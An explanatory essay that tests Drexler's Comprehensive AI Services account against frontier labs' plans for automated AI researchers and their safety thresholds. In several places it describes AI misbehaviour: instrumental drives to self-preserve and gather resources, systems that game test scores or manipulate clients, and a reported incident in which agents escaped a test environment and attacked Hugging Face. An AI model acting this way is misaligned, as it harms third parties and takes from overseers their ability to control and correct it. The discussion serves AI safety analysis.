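# Frontier labs' automated AI researchers as a test of the AI-services prediction

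## What the services account predicted about automating AI research

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed that AI could come to match or exceed people at every kind of intellectual work without any single machine having all of that ability. In this model, called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), general capability would come from many coordinated services, each performing some task for a client, and one of those services would develop new ones. Drexler had circulated the text in pieces since December 2016, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers who tended to picture advanced AI as one powerful agent.

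His model, the services account for short, includes a forecast that AI would take over AI research task by task, without needing self-directed general agents. That forecast can now be checked, as several leading developers have announced plans for automated AI researchers. OpenAI aims to have one by March 2028, which it describes as a system that can deliver larger research projects autonomously. It says it reached a first stage in September 2026, an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including tasks of a few days.

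### The self-improving machine

Drexler wanted to replace a picture that goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In the mid-1960s, Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human ability would soon fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He also worried about whether the machine would be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

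The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed that worry in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very capable machine need not have goals that people would approve of. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with a wide range of final goals would have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones: to stay in existence, keep their goals unchanged, become more intelligent, improve their technology and gather resources. An agent with those intermediate goals and far more ability than people would be very hard to stop.

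Drexler argued against a scenario in which one opaque system contains both the machinery for developing new abilities and the abilities themselves. The system rewrites itself, has goals in the outside world, and appears when people have no comparable AI of their own to use. The self-rewriting process is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), which originally meant an AI system repeatedly improving itself. AI companies now also use the term, much more loosely, for AI that helps build its successors, which is close to the alternative Drexler proposed.

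### Services, agents and self-directed general agents

A bounded service is a task that a system does for a client, with limits on the result, resources and time. Drexler's favourite example was translation, where the task ends once the text has been translated. He supposed that a translation system might one day have superhuman knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, because good translation can require all of it, and still have no aim beyond translating the passage it was given.

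Developers now commonly use "agent" to mean an AI system that chooses its own sequence of actions, using tools, to complete a task someone has given it. A self-directed general agent is a single broadly capable system that pursues open-ended goals of its own. Drexler called this an "AGI agent", after artificial general intelligence, and argued that this kind of agent was unnecessary.

An agent can deliver a bounded service. For example, an engineer might give an agent a software bug to fix, a limit on computing time and a deadline. The agent works out the steps, but it doesn't choose the assignment, and its work ends when the bug is fixed. Whether news of "AI agents" doing research refutes the services account therefore depends on where the agents' goals come from and whether their assignments end.

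OpenAI published GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report appeared, and he later wrote that the technology had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. Agents now usually start from a foundation model, a large model that a developer trains once on broad data and then adapts or prompts for many tasks. A language model on its own only continues text. It becomes an agent when developers add a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory, instructions and limits.

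The harness is ordinary software that runs the model in a loop. It sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools (such as a command line or a search function) and the format for requesting them. The model produces text that requests a tool, perhaps to run a test on some code. The harness runs the test and adds the output to the text that the model receives next, and the model then produces another request based on that result. The loop continues until the model's output indicates that the task is finished or the harness reaches a limit on time, money or steps. The model's parameters normally don't change during the job, so its memory of the job consists of the accumulated text and any notes the harness has saved.

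Programmers can also set the order of the model calls in advance, which makes the system a fixed workflow. For example, the model might summarise a paper, then write code, then check the code. The same foundation model can be used in a fixed workflow or in an agent, because the difference is in the software around it. Neither the model nor the software supplies an open-ended goal by default. An instruction to make as much money as possible, with no end date or budget, would come close to supplying one.

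### The argument from tasks

At a workshop in Puerto Rico in January 2019, Drexler (2019), in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, put the core of the case as a series of questions and answers. Research and development is "A bunch of tasks to automate". Automating it for AI leads to "Recursive technology improvement", which leads to comprehensive services. The fuller version in Drexler's report has two premises and a conclusion:

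- Advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks, a little at a time.
- The parts of AI research that machines do not yet do are human tasks.
- Therefore advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all of AI research, a little at a time.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the argument depends mainly on the first. Drexler labelled that premise a hypothesis, and anyone who thinks some human tasks can never be automated can reject it. The conclusion also doesn't specify what kind of machine does the automating. A single self-modifying agent that had learned every research task would satisfy it as well as a thousand narrow tools would.

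Drexler argued that that agent is unnecessary because research consists of many different tasks. These include developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and laying out chips, as well as work closer to the customer, such as consulting users, building prototypes, testing and monitoring. He called these tasks loosely coupled, meaning that each can proceed with limited knowledge of the others, and he held that none of them requires universal competence. A single agent would still have to do all of them because, as he put it, "drawing a conceptual boundary around a system does not simplify its contents".

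In recursive technology improvement, AI tools help people build better AI tools, without any program improving itself. For example, a program might find a better method for training neural networks. Engineers use that method to train a better program for finding training methods, then use the new program in the same way. Each program stays as its makers left it, but the technology improves across the whole research process, and improves faster as the tools get better. Drexler could point to modest beginnings from 2017: programs that searched for good training settings, better rules for updating a network during training, and better network layouts. He granted that people still had to define what the programs searched through, and that fundamental innovations would depend on human insight for some time.

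He also addressed the possibility that a breakthrough would produce a self-improving machine anyway. Such a machine, he argued, would have to be good at developing AI before it became good at anything like seizing power. Its developers could use that first skill in ordinary, open research, and would have little reason to seal it inside an opaque box and let it run.

The weak point in this account is its assumption that specialised systems can be loosely coupled. If the system that wrote an experiment's code is also best placed to interpret an odd result, a single system that does the whole job has an advantage over specialists that lose something when they hand work to one another. Drexler answered this objection mostly by analogy with companies, where organic chemists and financial managers work separately and their coordinator needs only part of what each knows. The analogy is fair up to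 a point, but companies divide labour partly because people learn slowly and cannot copy their knowledge to one another. Drexler acknowledged both limits and argued that specialisation would be useful even without them.

### Predictions about how automation proceeds

Seven checkable claims follow from what Drexler wrote, though he did not present a list of forecasts or say what would prove him wrong. His wording is usually definite enough to show what would count against each claim.

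Drexler's plainest prediction was that AI would automate research task by task and leave the familiar organisation of the work in place. In his sketch of a development project, people combine generic components and training methods with earlier products, train the result against task-specific measures, and revise it. AI could improve any part of this process without changing its structure. The prediction would fail if a system took over the whole research process at once, while people still did most of the separate tasks by hand. It would also fail if the automated work no longer divided into recognisable stages such as proposing an idea, writing the code, running the experiment and judging the outcome. The prediction is safe because Drexler made no assumptions about the order or speed in which tasks would be automated. Almost everyone expects partial automation before full automation, so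 seeing it happen would only weakly support the account.

Drexler took more risk with his claims about specialised components. He wrote that automated research can use "diverse, specialized AI tools", and he devoted a section of the report to the thesis that broad abilities rest on narrower ones. He cited Adam Smith on the division of labour in making pins, and a 2017 translation system in which a managing component sent each sentence fragment to several small "expert" networks from a pool of thousands. The experts came to specialise in different features of language although nobody had assigned them any. Drexler wrote of the AI of his own day that "Generality is a challenge, not a default", and he found it difficult to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalise over the full range of human knowledge.

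It would count against this prediction if a single general model, given little more than different instructions, did most research tasks as well as systems trained separately for each one. A loose reading of the prediction could accommodate even that result. The specialists in the translation example are parts of one trained system, and Drexler elsewhere compared services to tiles of various sizes, some of them large, that together cover a space of tasks. On this reading, one foundation model that acts as programmer, reviewer and manager in turn is a set of specialised components. The strict reading is that different tasks call for substantially distinct systems, which was the riskier prediction in 2019. It also fits Drexler's language better, since he wrote that an efficient translation system "will never plan a vehicle path".

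Drexler also expected the systems that build AI products to be separate from the products themselves. In his phrase, "stable systems build stable systems". An online translator doesn't need an AI laboratory inside it, and people can test a product before release if it doesn't change on its own. He added that if a developer pools data from *N* copies of a system, it gathers a given amount of experience in 1/*N* of the time that one copy would need, and the cost of training per copy falls by the same factor. A self-driving car that learned only from its own trips could not compete with a fleet that learned centrally. Improvement should therefore come in versions, as a developer repeatedly collects data, trains, tests and releases.

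A model that helps train its successor easily fits this prediction. On Drexler's view, an AI builder is itself a product of research, and the successor is a separate system that people can examine and decline to release. A working system that alters its own parameters or code as it runs, with no separate testing stage, does not fit. Drexler granted that "self modification" may be the natural name for what happens when new code automatically replaces the old. Whether a lab's system fits the prediction therefore depends on whether there is a release step and whether anyone could refuse to release the system at that point.

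### Predictions about demand and control

According to Drexler, people who thought self-directed general agents were more or less inevitable gave two reasons: self-improving AI would almost unavoidably produce them, or they would be so valuable that nobody could resist building them. He answered the first with the argument from tasks. He answered the second by arguing that buyers pay for results, such as a car driven, a spacecraft designed or a theorem proved, and care about quality, reliability and cost. If services can supply all of that, including new services on request, an agent with its own goals offers buyers nothing more. He called the incentives to build risky self-transforming agents "remarkably small".

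The prediction of little demand for self-directed general agents would fail if developers or their customers found systems that set their own aims more valuable than systems that take assignments, and paid more for them. Strong demand for agents that work longer on harder assignments would not be enough. Neither would an agent that someone built out of curiosity, since Drexler expected "Scientific curiosity and long-standing aspirations" to encourage people to build such agents, and limited his claim to the stronger incentives of military and economic competition. An assignment such as "Improve the next model" is harder to classify, because it is so broad that whoever accepts it must choose most of the goals along the way. In such cases, it helps to know who set the overall aim, whether the system has a budget it cannot increase, and whether the job has an end.

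Someone also has to decide what to research. Drexler expected human work in AI development to move "from technical implementation to general task description and performance evaluation", and he expected people to keep the highest decisions. People hand decisions in missile guidance and high-speed trading to machines because those tasks reward fast reactions. Strategy plays out over long periods, and quality matters more than speed. A system that can make an excellent decision can just as easily offer several excellent options, so leaders give up very little by keeping the choice. Because ceding it would expose them to a growing risk, he thought they would hold on to their authority "unless forcibly dislodged".

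Drexler's prediction that people would keep directing research would be false if a laboratory's leaders routinely let AI systems set its research goals, with no person reviewing the choice. It would also be false, though less visibly, if people kept approving choices they could no longer assess. But Drexler reserved fewer decisions for people than it may first appear. For basic AI research, he allowed for AI components that manage projects and allocate resources. For biomedical research, he foresaw the automation of "a full range of technical and managerial tasks". He even allowed that a leader short of time might scan a menu of options and make a "quick, gut choice". His prediction is therefore consistent with an AI system choosing the next day's experiments, but not with one choosing the laboratory's aims.

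Drexler predicted that people could oversee automated AI research without delaying it, which addresses the worry that competition will push them out for slowing it down. He distinguished three kinds of human involvement. Participation means acting inside the research loop, which may have to wait for the person. Guidance means setting objectives and judging results. Monitoring means watching information flows, resource use and the capabilities of the resulting systems, so that people can step in if something looks wrong. Guidance and monitoring happen outside the loop and need not delay it, so a laboratory could drop participation to move faster and keep the other two.

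This prediction rested on a distinction between basic research and applications. Drexler thought basic research could run fast with very little human intervention, because a better training algorithm doesn't affect the world until somebody builds something with it. Applications would get careful handling because their makers want them to work. It would count against his view if laboratories in practice either slowed their research to monitor it properly or cut back monitoring to keep up. Harm caused by a system that is still only doing research would be stronger evidence, because it would contradict the premise that research has no effect until it is applied. An agent with access to the internet or its developer's computers acts on the world before anyone has released anything. Drexler described the monitoring in general terms and put the nature of possible misbehaviour, and of the monitoring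 it would require, outside the scope of his discussion.

### A prediction about what training does

The last prediction is that optimisation narrows behaviour. Drexler argued that optimising a system for a bounded task strips out whatever the task does not need, just as a car built for racing cannot carry a busload of passengers. He wrote that well-optimised components of an AI development system would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This contradicted a common intuition among people who worried about AI risk. They tended to treat "optimisation power" as the dangerous ingredient, and expected a more strongly optimised system to be more capable in general and harder to contain.

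The reasoning depends on how developers score the system. Let the score be *V* − *aR* − *bU*, where *V* is the value of the completed task, *R* the resources used, *U* the unwanted effects on people, and *a* and *b* the weights developers give to *R* and *U*. An ability with no bearing on the task adds nothing to *V*, but it adds to *R* because storing and exercising it takes resources, and it may add to *U*. The harder developers optimise, the more thoroughly they remove such abilities. If *a* and *b* are close to zero, the pressure to remove them disappears and the conclusion no longer follows. Drexler stated explicitly that the objective must be limited in space, time and scope, and that the scoring must penalise resource use and side effects. He thought that services would naturally meet these conditions.

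Two kinds of observation would count against Drexler's account. The first is broad ability that survives heavy training for a narrow job, since he expected competencies far from the task to be "reliably absent". The second is bad behavior that becomes more common the harder developers train systems on bounded tasks: gathering resources the task does not require, deceiving evaluators, or resisting being switched off. In either case, a defender could reply that the developers never penalized resource use or side effects, a claim worth checking against how the training worked.

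Another difficulty, independent of those charges, is that *V* is in practice a measurement, such as the number of tests that a piece of code passes, and a system can raise it without doing the job. If code can pass the tests by cheating, strong optimisation will narrow behaviour around the score instead of the task the developer intended. Drexler recognised this problem in one setting. He warned that an AI adviser that developers optimise for results has an incentive to manipulate its client into taking its advice, and he proposed scoring the advice only on what happens if the client accepts it. He did not apply the point to the components of automated research, where he treated pressure for performance as a safeguard.

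### The concessions

The report has so many qualifications that it can seem to rule out nothing. It does not rule out agents. The subtitle of the section on automated research describes them as "useful products, not necessary components", and Drexler listed developing "stable, task-oriented AI agents" among the tasks of services. He conceded that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe general agents, and that general agents are best seen as a possible branch off the path of the services account. Because so many people dream of building artificial general intelligence, he thought it likely that someone would build it "unless actively prevented". Comprehensive services would make that easier, since a set of services able to implement any AI system can implement a dangerous one. Interacting services might also start to behave like an agent unintentionally, a possibility he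 marked for further study.

The definitions are just as flexible. Drexler told the Puerto Rico workshop that "comprehensive" in CAIS plays the same role as "general" in AGI, so anything useful a general agent could do for somebody is a service by definition. In the report he said that anyone who thinks such an agent could do more than the services account covers has either misunderstood the account or rejected it. The services account also predicts that broad services at a superhuman level "will (or readily could)" come before agents at that level, and no sequence of events can refute the "readily could".

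Drexler's account can be tested on its comparisons between services and self-directed general agents. He held that services are easier to build, come earlier and deliver everything of practical value, and that developers lose no speed by keeping to them. Evidence about what developers tried, what resources it took and why they changed course bears on all of these claims in a way that a product announcement does not. A defender can maintain the account whether or not powerful general agents exist. If a company releases one, the defender can call it a product. If it proves dangerous, Drexler warned of that, and if nobody builds one, he said the incentives were weak.

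### Description and advice

Drexler described the model on his slides as "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". The descriptive part, as his report explains, is that AI development already consists of increasingly automated research that yields task-performing products, and that this pattern extends all the way to superhuman ability. He also recommended keeping to the pattern deliberately, to avoid the dangers of self-modifying agents. He considered this overlap fortunate because people adopt safety advice more readily when it asks them to continue what they are already doing.

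The services account mixes prediction with advice, which makes it harder to score. A laboratory that builds a risky, open-ended agent has ignored the advice, but that doesn't make the advice false. Drexler prepared this defence himself by attributing unsafe work to "bad-actor risk" where developers can have safety with little loss of progress.

But he also made an empirical claim, that following the advice was natural, practical and compatible with efficient development. This implies that competent developers under commercial pressure would mostly build AI this way without anyone telling them to. One reckless company doing otherwise would not disprove the claim. But if most of the leading developers chose another approach because it worked better or cost less, the description would be wrong and the advice would lose what made it attractive. The developers' reasons therefore matter as much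 as their designs. We learn much more about the account from an agent that beats a well-made set of specialised services on cost than from one that a company builds because its founders have always wanted one.

### The search for bold predictions

Readers noticed the problem of testing the account almost immediately. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler over several months, wrote in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that the ideas deserved engagement, although he was sceptical of many of the conclusions. Other analyses followed on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. Most dealt with the model's implications for safety strategy and resource allocation, but in 2019 a participant there asked what the account's boldest empirical predictions were for the next ten years or less.

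The questioner called a prediction bold if it had a decent chance of being true under the services account but was unlikely under rival views, chiefly those of Bostrom and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Predictions that every camp shared were of less interest, however dramatic. The questioner also wanted to exclude theoretical disputes, such as how far high-level tasks break down into parts, unless someone could find a measurable stand-in. One possible stand-in was whether the most profitable automation services would show large economies of scope, meaning that a single supplier does many kinds of task more cheaply than separate specialists do.

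The replies show how difficult the exercise was. One participant guessed that Drexler would put the chance of AI research moving away from deep learning and reinforcement learning within a decade at perhaps 15%, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation most closely associated with Yudkowsky, might say 25%. Even if this outsider's guesses were accurate, they could hardly settle anything. If no such shift happened, the outcome would favour Drexler's view by a ratio of 0.85 to 0.75, or about 1.13 to 1, which is too little to change a reasonable person's mind.

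A more ambitious proposal concerned cognitively demanding jobs, such as lawyer, doctor, engineer, scientist and chief executive. A job would count as automatable once a publicly accessible AI service let an equally skilled person do it just as well in under a quarter of the time a specialist used to need, or let someone with little training do it in about the same time as the specialist. The prediction was that over 75% of the jobs would pass that test within the first 75% of the time remaining until someone developed a single superhuman general AI. If that system arrived in 2039, twenty years after the proposal, over 75% of them would have to be automatable by 2034. Another participant objected that a proportion can hide a trivial gap, since services that arrive only six months before the general AI would do little to vindicate the services account. The reply was that a figure in years would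 mostly reflect how soon a person expected superhuman AI and would have little bearing on the services account. Both points are fair. Another drawback is that nobody can score the prediction until the general AI exists and people agree that it does.

The answers on jobs and methods did not address AI research, but the questioner's definition of boldness can also be applied to the seven predictions, and by that definition some are much bolder than others. Task-by-task automation and the separation of builder from product were compatible with most views of the near future, including those of people who expected a self-improving agent eventually. That camp would have disputed the other claims in 2019: specialised components, little demand for self-directed general agents, and optimisation that narrows behaviour. The predictions about people fall somewhere between, because they depend heavily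 on how high-level a decision must be to count as direction and how much watching counts as oversight. Of all the suggestions in the thread, economies of scope came nearest to a usable test. If one general model, whatever its developers call it, can do the work of many specialised systems at lower cost, the prediction of specialised components is in doubt.

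## What frontier developers say they are building

A company's announcements can't establish whether one general model does the work of many specialised ones more cheaply, but they are better evidence of what the company intends. Two of the seven predictions are largely about intention: Drexler expected little demand for self-directed general agents, and he expected people to keep directing research. If a leading developer had announced a machine that would choose its laboratory's aims, both predictions would already be in doubt.

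### OpenAI's first plan

OpenAI wanted an automated researcher well before it set its current deadlines. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it announced a team whose goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Developers did this mainly by having people judge a model's answers, and OpenAI expected that method to fail once models became much smarter than their judges. The team would therefore build one such researcher, then use vast amounts of computing power to run it on aligning more capable systems.

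To train this researcher, the team planned to have other AI systems help people grade work too hard for them to grade alone. It would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model. It also planned to deliberately train some misaligned models to check whether its tests caught them. OpenAI gave the project four years and 20% of the computing power it had already secured. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, said on a podcast that month, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), that the last step would be to ask the automated researcher to "figure out how to align superintelligence".

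That assignment is about as broad as it can be, because people set the aim and leave almost every decision about how to reach it to the machine. The 2023 plan was also based on the premise that people would soon be unable to check the work directly, which is when their approval of it means least.

The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and Fortune (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into wider research. When he left, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune quoted the remark in August, as more safety researchers left. Fortune also reported that OpenAI never gave the team the 20% of its computing power it had promised.

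OpenAI kept the idea of an automated researcher after the team ended. Its purpose in 2023 was to solve alignment, but in OpenAI's later plans it does AI research in general, which could include alignment.

### The intern and the researcher

In a livestream on October 28, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). He described these two targets as the core of OpenAI's research programme. He also said, "We may totally fail at this goal" (quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*).

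Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the 2028 system would be "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects" (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). The system would form hypotheses, run experiments and write up the results with limited supervision. The intern was to handle complete packages of work and reliably propose follow-on experiments. Models of the time could manage tasks of about five hours. OpenAI planned to extend this by improving its algorithms and letting models compute for much longer on each problem, perhaps using a whole data centre for one question.

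Pachocki gave more detail in two interviews in the spring of 2026. Heaven (2026) reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that the 2028 system would consist of many agents and would take on problems too large or complex for people, in mathematics, physics and biology and even in business and policy. Pachocki thought models would soon be "capable of working indefinitely in a coherent way", and he imagined "a whole research lab in a data center", though he said "you still want people in charge and setting the goals." The intern was a more modest system that could take over tasks that would occupy a person for a few days. He regarded Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a very early version of the researcher.

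The other interview was for a podcast, which The Transcript Desk published as *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. Asked how he would recognise an intern, Pachocki said that it differs from a full researcher in how long it can work alone and how specific its instructions have to be. An intern needs to be given a particular technical idea to try or change to make to an evaluation. He did not expect any system in 2026 to act on an instruction as broad as improving the models or solving alignment, though he thought OpenAI might eventually build one that could. On this account, the difference between an intern and a full researcher is one of degree.

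On June 8, 2026, OpenAI restated the 2028 goal in softer terms. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that by March 2028 the company might have "a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems", working in tandem with its own staff. They wanted the automated researcher to stay "steerable, accountable, and connected to people". They also wrote that "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want" and that it would be unfulfilling and dangerous.

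OpenAI declared the first target met on September 6, based on its own measurements. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Altman repeated the claim at OpenAI's developer conference on September 29. *We now have an AI research intern* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman's colleague Tejal Patwardhan said there that OpenAI's models had completed more than a third of day-long research tasks with no human help. That figure implies that the intern still needs help with, or fails at, most day-long tasks. This is compatible with OpenAI's definition, which requires that a system can do such tasks but sets no success rate.

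Over those eleven months, OpenAI's definitions mostly moved closer to describing a bounded service. In October 2025 the intern was supposed to propose follow-on experiments reliably. The September 2026 definition leaves that out and covers only carrying out tasks that somebody else has defined well. The researcher went from delivering projects "autonomously" to doing a share of the work in tandem with staff, and by September OpenAI was describing a system that "can work under human supervision". OpenAI may have worked out what it meant. It may also have chosen more reassuring words after its agents caused public trouble that year. In July it had paused some training after agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

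### Whether OpenAI wants recursive self-improvement

In its September post, OpenAI gave several reasons for automating research, including cheaper AI and better defences against dangerous systems. It said these reasons do not mean that "rapid RSI [recursive self-improvement] is necessarily an outcome we should pursue", and that the decision to pursue it should depend on whether people can preserve control and on informed democratic choice. The company also said it does not yet know how to reach "aligned, full RSI" safely.

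That statement applies only to "rapid" recursive self-improvement (RSI). The same OpenAI post describes progress towards an aligned form of RSI as important for the company's mission. Pachocki (2026) was more direct in *An Alien Mind*, published the same day, writing that OpenAI steers its research towards RSI because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier". He stressed that he was describing where the current path leads, and that he did not think a great acceleration was the right collective choice for researchers. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until developers shared safety standards.

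A company can consistently think that everyone should slow down and still refuse to slow down alone, but this combination tells us little about what OpenAI would do if the others kept going. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, found Pachocki's argument circular at another point, where the strongest reason for training smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other smart models. Pachocki expects AI systems "to increasingly drive their own development", which is closer to I. J. Good's machine than to a set of tools. Yet the means he describes, automated research that produces new models for people to test, is what Drexler called recursive technology improvement.

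### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's most precise statements about automated research are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks. The policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company says it must take more precautions or provide more evidence of safety. The thresholds are not goals, but they are a fair guide to what Anthropic expected and when, because a company would have little reason to write detailed rules for an ability it thought its models would never have.

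The October 2024 version had a threshold for AI research that a model could reach in either of two ways. It could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely, or it could dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic estimated that effective compute for the leading models had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. It would count the speedup as dramatic if two years' growth at that rate happened, or was projected to happen, in one year. That is 35 × 35, or about 1,200-fold, which the company rounded to 1,000.

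In March 2025 Anthropic set separate thresholds for AI that could do a junior researcher's job and AI that could double the speed of the whole field. These are very different achievements, and a company might want different safeguards for each. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February 2026, has a plainer test of acceleration: whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

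Readers soon found that the phrase could mean either the combined progress of AI capabilities or the productivity of individual researchers, and Anthropic tightened the definition in version 3.1. The two can differ widely. If agents let every researcher write code and design experiments twice as fast, but the laboratory has no more chips, the experiments have to wait for chips and the models improve much less than twice as fast. By July, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect, Anthropic had revised the policy several times in under five months.

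On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The announcement was in an amended S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Anthropic based the judgement on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and explicitly not on what it had observed from current models. The statement is therefore a forecast about the speed of progress, made under a rule that had allowed for forecasts since 2024. The threshold would be met if people directed thousands of bounded services that together doubled the pace of research, which would easily fit Drexler's account. It would also be met if one agent ran the laboratory without people, which would contradict his account.

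The older test, which compared a model with an entry-level researcher, was a little more informative about the kind of system Anthropic had in mind. A model that does all of a junior researcher's work has to be broadly capable and fairly independent, but it does not need an aim of its own, because junior researchers take assignments.

Anthropic's leaders have described where AI development is heading more freely than the company's policy does. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has spoken of "a country of geniuses in a data center", and in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that AI might be only a year or two away from autonomously building its next generation. Jack Clark, a co-founder, described a machine-made proof in quantum computing in his newsletter as the work of "mostly automated synthetic researchers". But Engadget reported that Anthropic has also called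 on the industry to slow down so that AI does not develop its own successor. Amodei's statement about AI building its next generation is therefore better read as a prediction, and partly a warning, than as a product plan.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have comparable thresholds but measure them differently. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set a "high" level at giving every researcher an assistant equivalent to a capable mid-career research engineer. Its "critical" level was fully automated AI research, recognised either by a superhuman research agent or by a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 set its threshold at a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI algorithms, at about the same cost as the team. OpenAI's "high" level assumes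 a person working with an assistant, while its "critical" level and Google DeepMind's threshold describe AI doing the work instead of people. Neither of the latter two specifies who chooses the goals of that work.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft

Google DeepMind's leaders describe self-improvement as already under way but, unlike OpenAI, have given it no job title or delivery date. At Davos in January 2026, the lab's co-founder Demis Hassabis said it was still unclear whether the self-improvement loop that all the labs were working on could close without a person in it, and that such a system would carry risks. In November, The News International reported on an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). Only a month earlier,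 the lab had reported no significant speed-up in its own progress.

Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu can both be right because they meant different things by self-improvement. Hassabis was asking about a closed loop with no people in it, while Kavukcuoglu meant AI that helps engineers build its successors. A reader who takes Kavukcuoglu's remark in the older sense, of a system rewriting itself, will mistakenly think that Google has announced what Drexler argued nobody needed.

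Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came closer to the older sense. In an open letter of July 2025 he wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", and that the improvement was slow but undeniable. He told investors the same day that a system meant to become smarter than people could not learn only from people, so Meta would have to find a way for it to improve itself. His plan for using the result was more conventional. He wanted everyone to have a "personal superintelligence" that helps them pursue their own goals, and he contrasted this with other companies' hopes of automating all valuable work centrally. Self-improvement was therefore Meta's way of making a product that would serve its owner. Drexler drew much the same line between a system that develops AI and the services it delivers, although he would not have had the system improve itself.

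Two of Meta's own researchers, Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, argued for a different aim in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025). They called self-improvement "fraught with danger" and suspected that achieving it in full might take a long time. They proposed co-improvement, in which developers train AI systems to be good at doing research with people, from finding a problem to running the experiments. Models became good at coding because researchers built benchmarks and training data for it, and Weston and Foerster wanted the same effort to go into collaboration. They expected people to become better researchers along the way.

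Weston and Foerster argue that research shared between people and models is both safer and faster. They say it is safer because people who take part in each step are better placed to notice when something goes wrong, and faster because people and models are good at different things. If the speed claim is true, competition will favour keeping people involved, and nobody will have to be persuaded. But it is also the claim more likely to stop being true, since people add speed only while they can do something the models can't. Drexler was content for people to guide and monitor research from outside the loop, whereas Weston and Foerster want them to stay inside it, so their view demands more human involvement than the services account does. Their position paper does not commit Meta to anything.

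Microsoft has published rules of conduct for its models, while the other developers have published targets. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that the company's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. The draft requires models to accept being shut down, and to fail a job if they can finish it only by working around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to have a revised version guide development from 2027.

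The draft code is the closest of these documents to Drexler's view that every task should have limits the system has no reason to exceed. But it also says that models must fail rather than break rules. Drexler's translation system would not have needed this instruction, and including it implies that the company's models are general enough to find ways around the rules.

### The plans compared

Some of the plans are product targets, one is a tripwire in a safety policy, and another is a proposal by two employees. "Not specified" in a cell means that the developer's statement leaves the matter open.

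| Plan or statement | Scope of task | Duration | Who sets the goals | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's intern (announced September 2026) | Well-defined research tasks | Up to a few days of a skilled person's work | People | Human direction |
| OpenAI's researcher (due March 2028) | Larger research projects, in AI and other fields | Long projects; Pachocki expects models that can work indefinitely | People set the aims; who picks research questions is unclear | "Limited" in 2025 accounts; "under human supervision" in 2026 |
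| Anthropic's acceleration threshold (met on expectation, November 2026) | AI progress as a whole | Two years' progress in one | Not specified | Not part of the test |
| Google DeepMind's self-improvement | AI that helps build the next models | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified; Hassabis doubted that the loop would close without people |
| Meta, according to Zuckerberg | Systems that improve themselves | Not specified | Users, for the finished product | Not specified |
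| Meta's co-improvement paper | All stages of AI research | Continuing | People and AI together | People take part throughout |
| Microsoft's draft code | Any task given to its models | Any | People | Models accept shutdown and fail sooner than break rules |

### Demand for self-directed general agents

None of these developers has announced a system that pursues open-ended goals of its own. OpenAI's plans are the most detailed, so they come closest to a test of Drexler's prediction. The intern is consistent with that prediction because it is an agent that does bounded tasks assigned to it. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes it as a "parallel execution layer" around researchers who decide what needs doing.

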